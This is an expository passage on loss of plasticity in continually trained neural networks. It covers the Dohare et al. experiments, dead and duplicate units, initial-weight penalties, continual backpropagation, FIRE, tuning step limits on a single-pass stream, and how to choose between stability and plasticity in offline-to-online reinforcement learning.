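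Measurements inside the network can help with the diagnosis. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit that outputs zero for every example is dead, and counting dead units takes one pass over a sample of new data. Average weight size is also easy to track. Under Adam, the effect of large weights can be mistaken for that of a tight limit, because Adam's steps have a roughly fixed size. A step of 0.001 changes a weight of 0.01 by 10% but a weight of 1 by 0.1%.

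None of these signs is proof. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) found that weight size, weight rank, feature rank and the number of saturated units each correlated positively with plasticity in some learning problems and negatively in others. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) finds that the distribution of units' firing rates, where a unit's firing rate is the fraction of inputs for which it is active, tracks plasticity across methods and architectures. *Local Redundancy* (2026) derives a measure from how far the loss falls when a network trains on random labels, and reports that it predicts performance on future tasks better than existing indicators. Comparison with a fresh network is still the most direct test, because it measures learning itself.

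### The evidence that networks lose plasticity

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) is the main early demonstration of plasticity loss in modern networks. Its experiments ran standard training methods for far longer than usual on four kinds of changing data.

| Test | What changed | Result with standard training |
|---|---|---|
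| ImageNet photographs | A new pair of classes to tell apart in each task | Up to 88% correct on early tasks, near or below a linear model by the 2,000th |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Five more classes at a time, up to 100 | 5% less accurate at the end than a network retrained from scratch |
| Handwritten digits, one at a time | A new shuffling of the pixels every 60,000 images, for 800 tasks | Online accuracy rose at first, then fell steadily |
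| Simulated ant, trained with PPO | Floor friction, every 2 million steps | Good until the first change, then worse and worse |

Each ImageNet task had 1,200 training images, and the network passed over them 250 times. Every step size shown, from 0.0001 to 0.01, led to a large loss of plasticity, so smaller steps alone did not prevent it. On CIFAR-100, the network was ahead of the retrained network at first and fell behind only after 40 classes. Forgetting cannot explain why it fell behind, because it kept training on all the classes it had seen.

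The digit experiment is closest to online learning because it used one image per update, made a single pass through the data and gave no signal when the task changed. As online accuracy fell, the average weight grew, the units became more redundant and, at a step size of 0.01, up to 25% of the units died. Adam made the decline much worse, with about 60% of units dead. Performance on the ant task also collapsed when the friction never changed. PPO improved for about 3 million steps, but by 20 million the ant was failing in every episode.

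### Why a looser limit does not bring plasticity back

A dead ReLU unit has a gradient of zero on every example, so a larger learning rate still doesn't move its weights. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) describes such frozen units as one of two traps that gradient descent cannot leave. The other is duplicate units, which have the same incoming and outgoing weights. They receive the same gradients, so they stay identical whatever the step size.

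A network can also become stuck without any dead units. Suppose its outputs respond 10,000 times more strongly to gradient steps in one direction than in another. A step size small enough to avoid overshooting in the sensitive direction removes only about 1/10,000 of the error per step in the other. Rosseau and colleagues argue that the known causes of plasticity loss share this unevenness.

A limit can prevent some of this damage. For example, a unit might output max(0, w·x), with x always positive and w starting at 0.5. One bad example pushes w to −1 and the unit dies. Capping the step at 0.1 would have left w at 0.4 and the unit alive, although six such steps in a row would still kill it. Once w is negative, the unit's gradient is zero, so there is no step for the cap to limit. An anchor set at this point would not help either, because it would hold w at −1, and a Fisher-weighted penalty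 would give the weight zero importance.

Weight decay, a penalty on distance from zero, moves w from −1 towards 0 but never past it. A penalty λ(w − 0.5)² on distance from the initial weight does revive the unit, because it keeps moving the weight when the data no longer do. With η = λ = 0.01, w becomes positive after about 5,500 updates. This penalty therefore slowly resets the weight as well as limiting its movement.

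The results of Dohare and colleagues are consistent with this. On the digits, weight decay stopped the weights from growing and reduced the loss of plasticity, but units kept dying. On ImageNet, weight decay was enough to keep the network improving over at least 5,000 tasks. On the ant with constant friction, it made the collapse milder, but the weights became so small that the agent could not commit to good behaviour.

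### Penalties towards the initial weights

Kumar and colleagues proposed the penalty λ‖w − w_0‖², where w_0 holds the initial weights, and tested it on five image problems with 30 to 500 tasks. The penalty was among the top three methods on every problem and matched or beat continual backpropagation on four. Weight decay worked on two problems but lost much more plasticity on the other three. The penalty has to pull toward the initial weights, since pulling toward a new random set of weights at every step performed much worse.

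Later comparisons are less favourable to the penalty. Han, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *FIRE* that networks trained with it learned more slowly than those trained with their own method, particularly on two of three image benchmarks. Rosseau and colleagues note that the penalty could also hold a network back if good solutions lie far from its starting weights. They instead penalise each layer's weight matrix for deviating from one with orthogonal columns or rows of length 1. This keeps the layer from stretching some directions and flattening others, and it can revive dead units because it ties each unit's weights to those of the others. Their method matched or beat the alternatives in tests with up to 1,000 tasks, and took a few percent more computing time.

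The penalty also reduces retention, because parameters that recent data do not use drift back to their initial values, even when an old task still depends on them. Kumar and colleagues did not measure this effect, since they left forgetting aside.

### Restoring plasticity with a small change

Continual backpropagation, which Dohare and colleagues introduced, scores each unit by a running average of the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights. It gives the lowest-scoring units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so that replacing them does not disturb the output. With 512 units and a replacement rate of 10⁻⁵, it replaces about one unit every 200 updates. It eliminated the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100. Like the penalty, it measures usefulness on recent data, so it may discard a unit that only an old task used. The method in *Plasticity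 of Growing and Elastic Neural Networks in Online Continual Learning* (Kong, 2026) instead adds new units and removes dead ones at the start of each task, which kept accuracy high while the network stayed nearly the same size.

FIRE, which Han and colleagues published in February 2026, changes all the weights at once but as little as possible. For each layer's weight matrix W it looks for the nearest matrix V whose columns are orthogonal and have length 1:

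minimise ‖V − W‖² subject to VᵀV = I

Like the passive-aggressive update, this is the smallest change that meets a condition. The solution, V = W(WᵀW)^(−1/2), keeps the directions of W and sets every singular value (the factor by which W stretches a direction) to 1. For example, W = diag(3, 0.5) becomes diag(1, 1).

To save computation, FIRE scales W down to length 1 and repeats X ← 1.5X − 0.5X(XᵀX), typically five times. A singular value of 0.5 goes to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then almost exactly 1. A singular value of 0.01 grows by at most half each time and is still below 0.08 after five rounds, so this approximation only partly restores a direction that has almost collapsed.

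Han and colleagues trained image networks on 10% of the data and then on all of it. FIRE beat every alternative on two of three benchmarks and came second to a reset method called DASH on the third. With a language model of 100 million parameters, FIRE did better than continuing without a reset, and a complete reset did badly because it threw away too much. FIRE added less than 1% to training time.

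All these tests let the network train on the old data again after the change. Han and colleagues measure stability by the distance between old and new weights, and they say their main limitation is that they did not test with restricted access to past data. It is unknown whether FIRE preserves old skills in a learner that sees each example once and stores nothing. Such a learner would need to test its accuracy on old data just before and after the reset.

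### Choosing a limit without replaying the stream

Researchers often tune a limit by running the whole stream once for each candidate setting and keeping the best setting. *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) argues that this breaks the single-pass rule, so the reported results may be too good to reproduce in real use, where a learner sees its stream only once.

Lee, Hellan and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning*, measured how much accuracy is lost by tuning on the first task only and then keeping those settings. Across five methods and four image data sets, average accuracy was 0.62 points lower than with full replay when the network had to choose among all classes, and 0.91 points lower when it was given the task. On 20 tasks of unequal size, the loss was 0.39 points. Individual cases varied more, with one method scoring 46.1% instead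 of 51.9% on a set of object photographs.

This evidence for tuning a movement limit early is weaker than it looks. All five methods stored 5,120 old examples, which prevented much of the forgetting. Lee and colleagues also warn that the approach fails if the first task is a poor guide to later ones. The strength of an anchor penalty cannot be tuned on the first task, because there is no earlier learning to protect yet.

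Early data can provide the input scale, the typical update length, the noise level and a cap that only unusual steps exceed. STABLE sets its displacement budget this way. Tuning the strength of protection takes at least two or three tasks, and early data may not show the rate of later drift at all. If the tasks scatter around one mean, a step size tuned on early data also has to shrink according to the ln T/T rule.

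Several procedures make better use of the available data. The 2021 survey describes tuning on an early part of the stream, with as many passes as needed, then learning from the rest in a single pass. *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* (2024) proposes tuning on a simulated sequence of tasks and testing on a sequence built from a different data set. A company with two years of logs could similarly replay the first year to choose the limit and the second to check it.

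*A continual learning survey* (2019) gives a rule for setting the limit at each new task without old data. The learner first trains on the new task without protection and records the best accuracy, say 90%. It then starts again with a strong penalty on parameter movement and weakens it until accuracy comes within a chosen margin of the best accuracy. With a 5% relative margin, the target is 85.5%. If penalties of 1,000, 500 and 250 give 70%, 80% and 87%, the learner keeps 250. The rule needs several passes over the new task's data, and it assumes that the learner forgets least under the strongest acceptable penalty.

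If memory allows, two copies of the learner with different limits can run side by side, as in the methods for unknown drift. Comparing the two copies on online and held-out accuracy shows whether to raise or lower the limit.

Limited tuning works less well in reinforcement learning. Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, allowed tuning on only a small percentage of an agent's experience. DQN and SAC agents generally performed poorly under this restriction, while several methods designed to maintain plasticity did surprisingly well.

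### When to favour stability or plasticity

When a learner starts from a pretrained model, as many do, one measurement before online learning begins can help. In offline-to-online reinforcement learning, an agent trains on a fixed data set of past behaviour and then improves by acting. In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) compare the average return (total reward) in the data set with the return of the pretrained policy. They predict that online learning should stay close to whichever has the higher return.

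They split the best performance reached online into three parts:

best performance = starting level + stability + plasticity

The starting level is the better of the two returns. Stability is the lowest performance during online learning minus that level, and plasticity is the highest performance minus the lowest. If the starting level is 60 and performance falls to 40 and then rises to 85, stability is −20 and plasticity is 45, and the three add up to 85. An agent that collapses to zero before reaching 85 has a plasticity of 85, so high plasticity alone is no reason to loosen a limit.

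The experiments covered 63 settings, pairing each of 21 combinations of task and data set with three pretraining methods. Methods that stay close to the policy either collect new data before the first update or keep the cautious penalty from pretraining. Methods that stay close to the data keep replaying the old data set, with or without resetting the network. The table shows how many settings the best method of each kind won.

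| Better before online learning | Staying close to the policy won | No clear difference | Staying close to the data won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained policy (32 settings) | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| About equal (8 settings) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Data set (23 settings) | 1 | 3 | 19 |

The prediction matched the result in 45 of the 63 settings and was the opposite of it in 3. Always predicting that the policy would do better would have been right in 27. The rule is least useful when the two returns are about equal, but the choice also matters least there, since the average gap was below 0.1 in six of those eight settings.

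The strength of the limit mattered as well as its reference point. When the pretrained policy was better than the data set, collecting 5,000 steps of new data before the first update beat the cautious penalty in 27 of 32 settings. The penalty reduced early losses but held back later improvement, and it did better only when the policy was already close to the best possible. When the data set was better, resetting the network and replaying the data beat replay without a reset in 13 of 23 settings, even though the reset erased the agent's initial performance. A tight limit around the starting parameters therefore makes sense when the pretrained model is already nearly as good as it can get. If the model does worse than the data it learned from, a loose limit or a reset is the better first choice, provided the old data are still available to replay.
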